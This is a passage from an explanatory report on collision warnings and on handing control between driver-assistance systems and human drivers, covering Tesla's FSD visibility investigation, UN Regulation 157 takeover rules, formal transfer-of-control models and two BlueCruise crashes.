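Manufacturers also hear about false alarms much sooner than about misses. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew a test version of Full Self-Driving less than a day after releasing it because users complained of false collision warnings and other problems (Carrier Management, 2021). A driver who gets no warning and corrects the car herself may never realise that it should have warned her. This difference probably tempts manufacturers to set warning thresholds too high.

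### Earlier warnings cost more false alarms

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a place where a pedestrian may step into the road. To stop in time, an attentive driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs the warning 2.5 seconds before the car would get there. A distracted driver who responds in 3 seconds needs it 4 seconds before.

At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian is 3.5 m from the car's path when the attentive driver needs the warning, and 5.6 m away when the distracted driver needs it. Many people 5.6 m away will stop at the kerb or turn along the pavement, so a warning early enough for the distracted driver will be false more often.

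The extra time from an earlier warning can still help. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002) tested warnings on distracted drivers in *Collision Warning Timing, Driver Distraction, and Driver Response to Imminent Rear-End Collisions in a High-Fidelity Driving Simulator*. Compared with no warning, an early warning reduced collisions by 80.7 percent and a late one by 50 percent. But a short simulator drive can't show how many false alarms the earlier setting would cause over a year of commuting.

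### False alarms, nuisance alarms and trust

A false alarm warns of a hazard that isn't there, as when the software mistakes a bridge for a stopped car. A nuisance alarm is correct but useless, as when the vehicle ahead is braking but the driver has already seen it and has her foot on the brake. Better sensing reduces false alarms, but nuisance alarms can occur even with perfect sensors. To avoid them, the car has to take into account what the driver has seen and is already doing.

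*The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) found that alarms with no visible cause reduced drivers' trust and made them less likely to act on later warnings. Unnecessary alarms with a cause that drivers could see did not have this effect, perhaps because they helped drivers learn how the system worked.

People also respond less often to alarms that are less often right. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task while alarms sounded in the background. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded at roughly the rate at which their alarms were true. If drivers did the same with the detector whose warnings are true 8.7 percent of the time,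 they would ignore more than nine out of ten true warnings.

They probably wouldn't go that far. The students lost little by ignoring an alarm and couldn't look up to see whether it was true, whereas a driver can usually check through the windscreen. Evidence from real work is also more encouraging. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts at American air traffic control centres, nearly half of them false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true ones or responded later. Many had already noticed the conflict and acted before the alert, which a distracted driver can't do.

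Warnings also help on the road, despite their false alarms. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) found that cars with a forward collision warning but no automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 27 percent less often than similar cars without the warning. This evidence is good, but it mostly comes from people driving by hand, so it may not apply to supervisors who expect the car to brake.

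### Graded warnings

A graded warning starts quietly when danger is possible and becomes stronger as the danger becomes likely. A false alarm at the quiet stage does little harm, so engineers can set a low threshold there and keep the loud alarm for stronger evidence.

Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004) compared graded warnings with a single alarm in *Collision warning design to mitigate driver distraction*. Participants used an email system while driving a simulator, and the car ahead sometimes braked unexpectedly. Graded warnings gave them a larger safety margin and led to fewer inappropriate responses to nuisance alarms. Participants also trusted them more.

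A graded warning works only if the danger develops gradually. When a car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary vehicle three seconds away, the detector may have to start with the loudest stage.

### Light, sound, vibration and speech

A light can show exactly where a hazard is, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss it. Sound and vibration reach her wherever she is looking. The meta-analysis of takeover times by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster with sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone or no signal. Those signals were takeover requests, but getting the driver's attention is much the same problem for a warning.

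Combining signals helps a little. Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over again*, had 24 people respond to sound, a vibrating seat or both when a stationary vehicle blocked their lane. They touched the steering wheel sooner with both than with vibration alone, but they didn't brake or change lanes measurably sooner. Some signals came only from the left or right to suggest a direction, but most participants never noticed, and nearly all participants passed on the left whatever the signal.

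In the 2004 experiment on graded warnings, participants found a vibrating seat less annoying than a sound. Annoyed drivers switch warnings off, so this could matter more than a small difference in response time.

Speech can explain the danger, but it takes longer. A car at 30 m/s travels 60 m during a two-second sentence, so speech suits a hazard that is still some distance away. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues compared spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. People drove better after hearing the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, than after hearing only that the car was braking. Hearing both led to the safest driving but left people feeling worse.

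### Cars that adapt their warnings

Newer systems use language models to converse with the driver and remember how she responded on earlier trips. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews the evidence for such systems, mainly at Level 3. In its example, a car approaching unfamiliar roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances at the road and replies that she is ready.

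Her reply could mean that she understands the road layout, is confident in the car or is only being cooperative. Her glance is also harder to interpret than a spontaneous one, because the car prompted it. A model that predicts readiness from unprompted glances may therefore be less accurate once the car starts asking questions.

A conversation also uses up the time it is meant to save. At 30 m/s, the car travels 90 m during a three-second exchange, and thinking about the answer takes the driver's attention away from the road. Feng argues that a question is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the driving decision outweighs the time and attention the question takes. The car also needs a plan for what to do while it waits, and what to do if the driver answers unclearly or not at all.

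The benefit of such prompts is easy to overestimate. If a car prompts mainly in easy situations, or prompts drivers who respond well anyway, prompted drivers will do better than others even if the prompts are useless. Feng therefore recommends randomised comparisons in simulators and records of when the car withheld a prompt. In one test-track study, conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it is still unclear whether they would have taken over any better.

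Warnings adapted to a driver can also become outdated. A car may have learned that its driver needs only a soft chime, but after a software update it may handle some situations worse than she expects. She may then need a stronger warning in those situations.

### Warning about the controller's own decline

A controller can detect a stopped truck more easily than it can detect that it has become worse at detecting trucks. The driver can see fog or a low sun, but she can't see how much of the road the cameras still show. According to Digital Trends (2026), one Tesla driver reported that Full Self-Driving didn't slow down in fog for a railway crossing while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment.

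A controller can look for the cause of the problem, for example by measuring contrast or counting the pixels that glare has turned white. It can also estimate how uncertain its conclusions are. One way is to compare the estimates of several neural networks that were trained separately. If five networks place the edge of the lane within a few centimetres of each other, the estimate is probably sound, but if they differ by a metre, the car should slow down and warn the driver.

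An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the software is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by distorting images, including with artificial fog. As the distortion increased, the networks became less accurate and their uncertainty estimates less reliable. Groups of networks did best, but their estimates also got worse. The estimates are therefore least reliable when a driver most needs a warning.

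Even an accurate estimate affects how people supervise. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013), 59 Swedish drivers supervised a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself. That group trusted the car less and took control faster when necessary, but also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is reasonable if the display is always right, but in a Level 2 car, a driver who relies on the display is at greater risk when the controller misjudges its own ability.

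### Tesla in glare, fog and dust: investigation EA26002

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers of poor visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The investigation covers nine crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal.

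FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes failures at the first two steps of the warning chain. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare or fog can therefore cause FSD both to miss a vehicle ahead and to fail to warn the driver in time.

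The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if that is right, fog and dust still scatter light before it reaches the camera.

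In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching off. The agency also requests the detector's thresholds and its counts of all four outcomes. It asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether these changes caused more misses.

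NHTSA also asks why Tesla weakened its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 by changing the message from red to yellow and removing the chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen is more likely to miss a silent message. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, since a chime that keeps sounding in fog the car is handling well is a nuisance alarm. The agency wants to see any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

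Drivers also have to believe the alert. The letter asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes Musk's claim has less reason to heed a visibility warning. NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

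These crashes give good reason to suspect a defect, but they can't show how often the warning fails without a count of how often FSD met poor visibility and warned the driver correctly. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA summary that opened the engineering analysis, says this may have led to under-reporting. It lists six more recent incidents that the agency still had to analyse.

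Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about alert thresholds and the trade-offs of reducing false detections. In October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way.

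## Handing control back to the driver

Unlike a warning, a takeover changes who is driving. For a few seconds, the car may depend on a driver who has only just looked up, or nothing may be steering it because the system has released control while the driver still expects it to steer.

### Seven steps

A Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads, and it is approaching roadworks that its controller can't handle. To hand over control safely, the controller must complete seven steps, each of which needs different information.

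| Step | About the road | About itself | About the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the limit | Where the roadworks begin | Which conditions it can't handle | Whether anyone is there to take over |
| Choose the moment | How far away they are | How long it can keep driving | How long she is likely to need |
| Signal | How urgent the problem is | Which lights, sounds and vibrations work | Where she is looking |
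| Confirm that she is ready | What she needs to have noticed | How often its camera misjudges people | Where her eyes and hands are |
| Transfer | Whether the car is in a bend | How much steering force it is applying | Whether she is steering or only touching the wheel |
| Check the result | Whether the car is staying in its lane | Whether it can still help | Whether her steering is steady |
| Act if nobody responds | Where a stop would be least dangerous | Which brakes, motors and sensors still work | Whether she may yet respond |

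The first step matters most, because if the controller doesn't predict its own limit, none of the other steps begins, and the result is the silent failure described earlier. If the mistake is at the fourth step, the controller has identified the roadworks but hands the car to a driver who isn't ready for them.

### What Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for most of these steps. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature, at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. A UN treaty record lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. The figures below come from the version in force since January 2023. Judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the four supplements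 adopted since then cover topics such as data records, electrical interference and lane changes, and do not change the takeover rules.

The timing of a takeover request depends on its cause. For an event known in advance, such as the exit the driver plans to take, the controller must issue the request early enough that the car could still stop before reaching it if the driver never responded. For a problem discovered on the way, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a fault that leaves the controller unable to meet the regulation, it must issue the request on detection.

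The controller then keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may stop the car only if the situation requires it, for example because traffic is blocking the way. The request begins with a light and either a sound or a vibration, and it includes a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Within 4 seconds it must become more intense and include something the driver can feel. If she still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started. In a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

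At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in those 10 seconds. Stopping at 4 m/s², normally the hardest braking it should aim for in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 m. Unless the car slows down earlier, the request for the driver to take over for a motorway exit must come at least 524 m, or about 19 seconds, before the point where the controller has to stop driving.

The controller cannot give the driver that much warning of an obstacle. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect things 150 m ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes 130 m of that distance. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the controller to stop the car behind a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. It also forbids the controller from switching itself off because a collision has become hard to avoid.

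### Who counts as ready

While the controller drives, it must keep checking that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two different signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control that only the driver can operate. Otherwise the car warns her immediately and issues a takeover request at most 15 seconds later. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car issues the request without that warning.

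On the slowest timings allowed, a driver who fell asleep just after passing the check would travel for 30 seconds before the warning, 45 before the request and at least 55 before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover about 2 km in those 55 seconds. Such a delay would be reckless in a Level 2 car, but it is tolerable here because the controller is supposed to handle the driving in the meantime.

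The standard is higher at the moment of transfer. During a takeover request, the controller may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that she is attentive, meaning that her gaze is mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or that her head is turned towards the driving task. To help her become attentive, any film or game on the car's own screens must stop when the request begins, but this rule doesn't cover her handheld phone.

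A driver can meet this standard well before she understands the traffic around her. The rules on switching the system off don't require the car to check how well she drives afterwards. They allow some steering support that fades out, and they require automatic emergency braking to stay on.

### If nobody takes over

In the minimal-risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights, slows down and stops in the least dangerous place it can reach. Any car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while doing this, so that it has a chance of reaching a slower lane or the hard shoulder. It normally waits at least 3 seconds before the first lane change. If it can't get across, it stops in its own lane, where it poses the dangers seen in the Florida and Arizona crashes.

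The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. Once it has stopped, it may not move off without her input, and she can't use the system again until she restarts the car.

Regulation 157 may come to cover fewer cars. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a supplement described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would not apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulations.

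### At Level 2 there is no promised notice

A Level 2 driver can't count on any of this. The UN rules for Level 2 do include an order to take over, but the system gives it because she has looked away, after 13 seconds at the latest, and the road ahead may be clear. SAE's definition of Level 2 doesn't require the controller to keep driving while she gets ready, because she is already the fallback.

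A Level 2 car could still warn the driver early when it can. If its map shows roadworks a kilometre ahead, an early request to take over has little downside. The danger is that after twenty such requests in a row, the driver has good reason to expect the car to warn her every time, and the next problem may be one it hasn't detected.

### A formal model of the transfer

An engineer who follows the UN rules still has to decide how certain the car must be that the driver is ready, how often to signal and when to give up on the handover. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) treats these decisions as a single planning problem. Its central rule is that whoever is in control must be able to drive in the current situation, so the controller may not continue into a stretch of road it can't handle or hand control to a person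 who can't take over.

The transfer can be modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker acts step by step, knowing how likely each action is to change the situation but unable to observe the situation completely. In a car, the state includes who is driving, how much time is left, which signal is on and whether the driver is ready. The controller can observe all of these except the driver's readiness, which it has to estimate from her behaviour. It can signal in different ways, wait, hand over control or stop the car.

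A small version with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together. The controller starts out believing that there is a 30 percent chance that the driver is ready. It works in rounds of 3 seconds. In each round it signals, and if she was distracted, there is a 60 percent chance that the signal makes her ready. Once ready, she stays ready. After the first signal the belief is therefore

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

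Then the camera checks her eyes. It reports "eyes on the road" for 90 percent of ready drivers, but also for 20 percent of distracted ones. If that is what it reports, Bayes' rule gives

(0.72 × 0.9) / (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2) = 0.92

If it reports "eyes away", the belief drops to 0.24.

Handing the car to an unready driver carries a penalty of 1,000. Stopping carries a penalty of 20 because of the delay and the traffic behind, and each signal carries a penalty of 1 for the annoyance. If the belief that the driver is ready is 0.92, handing over has an expected penalty of 0.08 × 1,000, or 80, so stopping is better. Handing over beats stopping only when the belief exceeds 0.98. A second round that also ends with "eyes on the road" raises it to 0.993, which is enough to hand over.

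The controller can find its best plan by working backwards from the last moment at which it could begin to stop. If b is the belief and n the number of rounds left, the lowest expected cost is

V(b, n) = the smallest of: cost of handing over now; cost of stopping now; cost of a signal + expected V(new b, n − 1)

The car in this example is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², so it has to start braking 225 m before the roadworks. It travels 90 m during each round.

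| Distance to the roadworks at the start | Rounds available | Best first action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 m | 1 | Begin to stop | 20 |
| 405 m | 2 | Signal | 14 |
| 495 m | 3 | Signal | 10 |

If there is time for only one round, signalling the driver is pointless in this model, because even the best camera report would leave the controller too uncertain to hand over. A real car would signal anyway while it slowed down. With two rounds, signalling is worthwhile, and a third round reduces the expected loss further. Extra notice helps because it gives the controller time to find out whether the driver has responded, even though she responds no faster.

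"Hierarchical" in the title refers to a second layer, which plans the route. This layer uses the probability of a successful transfer of control to decide whether to take a road that needs the driver. A slower road that the controller can manage alone may be better than a faster one that depends on a drowsy driver.

The probabilities are the weak point. In the example, two good camera reports gave the controller high confidence only because the model treats them as independent. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about work will appear attentive in both reports. The rule that someone able to drive must be in control also assumes that the controller can detect the limits of its own ability and stop safely. A Level 2 controller often can't detect those limits and may not be able to stop safely.

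### Conditions that hold in the worst case

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2014) approaches the problem through logic. It sets four conditions for a controller that sometimes needs a human driver. The controller must use what it has observed so far to decide whether to call the driver, call as little as possible, and call at least a time T before it could fail. It must also drive correctly until the driver takes over.

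To build such a controller, engineers specify what the car must always do and what they assume about other traffic. Software then searches for a way of driving that meets these requirements whatever the traffic does within those assumptions. If there is none, the software identifies the moves by other vehicles that would force the car to fail, and programs the controller to alert the driver to take over before those moves can happen.

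The two approaches differ mainly in how they model the driver. Li and colleagues assume she needs at most T seconds to take over. The controller has a guarantee if that is true and the assumptions about traffic hold, but not if she needs T plus one seconds. Wray and colleagues allow for a driver who may not respond, but as a result their plan is only good on average, given the probabilities they put in.

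Regulation 157 resembles the logical approach: its T is 10 seconds, and the car must keep driving correctly until the transfer. It has no equivalent of the second condition, because it doesn't limit how often a car may request a takeover. It also requires a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver needs longer than T, which is probably its most valuable rule because takeover times vary widely.

### Planning ahead to get more notice

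If extra rounds are so useful, the controller should check for danger earlier. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose adding a planner that uses a simplified model of the road to predict where the controller's decisions will lead. The model contains features such as the car's position and speed, and actions such as accelerating or changing lanes. A second program compares the predicted sequence of situations with descriptions of dangerous ones and rates how critical the sequence is.

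If the rating is bad, the planner first looks for another way to drive. A car following a truck with an unsecured load towards a construction zone might drop back now and so need no takeover. If there is no alternative, the planner can ask the driver to take over well before the problem is in view. At 30 m/s, a prediction that reaches 600 m ahead gives the driver 20 seconds of warning, compared with 5 seconds for sensors that reach 150 m.

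The planner can predict only from what its model contains, which won't include a stationary car just over a crest. Predictions also get less accurate with distance, so some early takeover requests will prove unnecessary. Collision warnings involve the same trade-off between early notice and false alarms.

Wiehr and colleagues also want the car to explain takeovers to the driver, and they propose an experiment to test this. Some takeovers would have only a beep, and the others would add a spoken request before it, an explanation after it, or both. They present only a plan, so the benefit remains a hypothesis. The timing could matter a good deal, because a request before the beep comes when the driver has time to spare, while an explanation after it comes just when she needs her attention for the road.

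### How to ask, and how early

*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies. In the first, the position of the takeover request affected whether some people noticed it. Twenty-nine participants typed city names or searched for a shape on a tablet while the car drove. Seven seconds before the car would have hit an obstacle such as a crashed car or a roadblock, the request appeared as a symbol, either in their line of sight on the road ahead or on a screen 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. They had to press a button on the wheel to take over.

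The 29 drivers missed 18 of roughly 230 requests. A clustering program sorted them into two groups by where they looked. The 14 who looked at the road for longer missed 4 requests and took about 2.75 seconds to respond with either display. The 15 who looked at the tablet for longer missed 14, 12 of them on the low screen. If each missed request counts as 7 seconds, this group responded about a second faster to the display in their line of sight than to the low screen.

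The people who watched the road more also solved more tasks on the tablet and made fewer mistakes, so they may simply have been better at doing two things at once. The two groups also overlapped a good deal, which makes the comparison exploratory. The requests seem to have been purely visual, whereas Regulation 157 also requires a sound or vibration, so drivers should miss fewer requests in a real car.

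The average response times in the same study leave out the drivers who matter most, those who missed the request to take over. Drivers who responded took an average of 2.92 seconds on faster rural roads and 2.43 seconds in the city, but drivers missed 11 requests in the city and only 7 on rural roads. When the missed requests are included, the difference between the two settings is no longer statistically significant.

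The second study gave 37 people, with an average age of about 25, a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation stopped driving at 70 km/h. There were no obstacles, and they then drove by hand for 40 to 60 seconds. Some waited until the countdown had run out before they began steering, which left them no time in reserve, however long the notice was. A countdown may therefore be a poor way to give drivers plenty of time. The car would make better use of the same seconds by telling the driver to look up immediately, then transferring control once it has confirmed that she has.

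Gomaa and colleagues recommend adapting takeover requests to the situation. When there is no hazard but the surroundings are demanding, they favour longer notice and a display in the driver's line of sight. When there is a hazard in simple surroundings, they suggest shorter notice and the low screen. The advice on hazards has weak support. The study with hazards always gave 7 seconds' notice, and the study that varied the notice had no hazards, so neither tested shorter notice of a hazard. The low screen is also where the less watchful group missed most of its requests.

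### Takeovers the controller did not request

In a Level 2 car, the driver often starts the takeovers that prevent crashes. For example, she notices the car following old lane markings and steers the other way while the steering motor is still pulling against her. If the motor's torque stops abruptly, the force she was using to hold the car straight suddenly turns the wheel, and she swerves. Fading the torque out over about half a second avoids this, but she has to steer against it for that long.

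The car must also distinguish a deliberate steering correction from an accidental knock by a knee or an arm reaching for a bag. Suppose a knock applies 3 N·m for 0.1 seconds, while a deliberate correction applies a sustained 2 N·m. If the automation switches off whenever torque reaches 2.5 N·m, it will disengage for the knock but not for the correction. Requiring at least 1.5 N·m for 0.3 seconds handles both cases correctly, but it delays the handover by 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m.

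Regulation 157 requires a threshold of this kind, with both a force and a duration, and the threshold must vary with whether the driver is attentive. A light pull on the wheel can then return control to a driver who is watching the road, while a harder knock from a driver looking at the back seat does not. The dedicated off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and when the driver uses it, the car must make sure that she has control of the steering.

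Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel doesn't switch off the automated steering, since that would leave no one steering the car. If the driver brakes with her hands off the wheel, the car slows down but keeps steering and issues a takeover request. Pressing the accelerator or switching on the indicator also triggers this request.

### Mode confusion

An accidental disengagement is most dangerous when the driver doesn't notice it. Suppose a Level 2 car's lane centring switches off when the driver turns the wheel, but its cruise control stays on. She nudges the wheel while reaching for her sunglasses. The car holds its speed and, on a straight road, stays in its lane for a while without help, so everything feels the same. When the road bends, she expects the car to steer, and on the bend calculated earlier she has 1.1 seconds to react.

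Mode confusion is a driver's false belief about which functions the controller is performing. It can begin, for example, when she presses the button and the system doesn't start because the lane markings are too faint. She may be wrong about whether lane centring is on even if she knows exactly what it can and can't do, so her mistake differs from over-trust in the ordinary sense.

The United Nations regulation guards against this in several ways. The car must show that the system is active with a signal the driver can see in her peripheral vision. It must also show her when it has blocked an attempt to turn the system on. When the system switches off, the car must make a sound, unless an audible takeover request came first. Once the system is off, no other function that continuously steers the car or controls its speed may start automatically. Without this last rule, the car could drop from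 Level 3 to Level 2 while the driver was reading, and she might not know that she now had to supervise it.

Level 2 cars often combine several functions that switch on and off separately, so the driver has more to keep track of. In the survey of owners by Mueller and colleagues, more people failed the test on reading their car's display than passed it. This evidence is indirect, since someone who misreads a display in a questionnaire may still notice on the road that the car has stopped steering. But the display is one of the main ways drivers are meant to find out.

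Some drivers know the system is on but are unsure what it will do. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026), 16 American owners described theories they had built from experience. One had watched the car swerve around a deer but drive straight over large boxes and potholes. Another had concluded that it avoided nothing "that does not look like a cone". A third said the car tried to stop at the top of a hill because it couldn't see that the road continued.

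A better mode display wouldn't help these drivers, because they already knew which mode the car was in. Their theories had some practical use, since one led a driver to keep the system off along crowded seafront streets. But a software update can make a theory wrong overnight. Twelve of the 16 drove Teslas, and Perry and Ammari recruited mostly online and at charging stations, so the interviews show what such beliefs look like but not how common each one is.

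### When the controller should resist the driver

After a crash in Texas in 2026, investigators found that the driver's accelerator input had overridden the system. That finding alone doesn't show whether the driver meant to accelerate. A driver may want to go faster than the automation does, mistake the accelerator for the brake, or rest a foot on the pedal without thinking. The car receives much the same signal in all three cases.

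When the driver's commands conflict with the controller's, the driver usually has priority, and at Level 2 there are strong reasons for this. The driver is there to correct errors that the controller fails to detect, so a controller that can reject commands it classifies as dangerous can reject the ones that would save her. It would also be unfair to hold her responsible for a car that may override her commands. And she has to know what a pedal will do before she presses it, since a pedal that works only sometimes adds another kind of mode confusion.

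However, people sometimes press the wrong pedal, and a driver who thinks she is braking is likely to press harder when the car speeds up. People also panic, faint and fall against the controls. Steering can go wrong too. In De Winter's figures on emergency steering, drivers who could correct the automation spoiled many manoeuvres that would have worked.

Both arguments fit into one comparison. Let q be the probability that the command is a mistake. The controller should resist if

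q × harm from obeying a mistaken command > (1 − q) × harm from blocking a correct one

In a car park with a wall 5 m ahead, obeying a mistaken stamp on the accelerator might do 100 units of harm, and blocking a deliberate one only 5, so the controller should resist if the chance of a mistake is above about 5 percent. On a railway crossing with a train coming and a lowered barrier in front, the harms are reversed. The controller should then obey unless the chance of a mistake is above about 95 percent, but it can apply this rule only if it has information about the train.

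Limits on the driver's accelerator input are easier to defend than limits on brake input, because a car that wrongly ignores the accelerator usually ends up slower than the driver wanted, whereas one that wrongly ignores the brake keeps its speed.

Regulation 157 makes this distinction. If the driver brakes harder than the system, her braking must prevail. Her accelerator input may prevail, but while the system is active, that input must not make the car break the regulation's other requirements, such as keeping a safe distance. The car may weaken or block input to any control if it has detected that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. It may also delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. These exceptions do not fit well with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system at any time.

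A collision is "imminent" only once braking at less than 5 m/s² would no longer prevent it. In a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, the controller could therefore block the accelerator only in the last 19 m, or 1.4 seconds. Blocking it is still useful then, because full braking can stop the car in that distance on a dry road. The late threshold also limits the harm if the controller is wrong, because the driver is free to act as she likes until then.

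The United States doesn't apply the regulation, so its requirements didn't cover the car in Texas. A modest version would also suit a Level 2 car. When its sensors show an obstacle close ahead and the driver floors the accelerator, the car could hold back for a second, sound an alarm, and then accelerate if she lifts her foot and presses again. This would catch many wrong-pedal errors, but it would delay a driver who has to get away by a second or two. It wouldn't stop an impatient driver who presses twice, or help when the car hasn't detected the obstacle. Whether it could have helped in Texas depends on what the system had detected ahead when the driver pressed the pedal.

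## What crashes and crash rates show, and who is held responsible

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and test tracks, where volunteers know that researchers are watching. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es driving hands-free with BlueCruise hit stationary cars at motorway speed. Both had a camera that recorded where the driver was looking, so the crashes provide unusually detailed evidence of supervision failing on real roads.

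### Two crashes, eight days apart

The table summarises the reconstruction in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| | San Antonio, 24 February, 9.48 pm | Philadelphia, 3 March, 3.16 am |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
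| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds, according to the camera | On the central screen for 4 seconds | On the road throughout |
| Monitoring system's assessment | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. The police saw no sign that he was drunk. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the stopped Honda was clearly visible from about 400 m, or 12 seconds, away. The Chevrolet that swerved around the Honda probably didn't block his view of it, because the Chevrolet's driver estimated that at least five seconds passed between her lane change and the crash, which she saw in her mirror.

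In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. Each look at the road reset the car's five-second distraction timer. None of his looks at the screen lasted two seconds, the longest glance that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens allow, so his inattention was apparent only from the glances taken together.

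For its top ratings, Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, requires a car to catch such patterns by warning a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. NTSB says the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. That seems too high. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the lapse that set it off fell outside those 30 seconds. But the recordings still support a total of at least 10 seconds, enough to reach Euro NCAP's limit.

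The 23-year-old Philadelphia driver had been drinking. NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and a blood test also found cannabis. A picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver look at a phone held there in the same model of car, the monitoring system consistently reported that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column, facing the driver, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

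Her speed left little time to react. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 122 m to stop from 72 mph, but only 59 m from the 45 mph speed limit. Drivers on that road could see about 160 m ahead, but a Hyundai in front of her may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. Two seconds before impact, the Hyundai had already changed lanes and her Ford was 64 m from the first stopped car. Even if that car became visible only then, an attentive driver at the speed limit could just have stopped.

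### Why neither car braked

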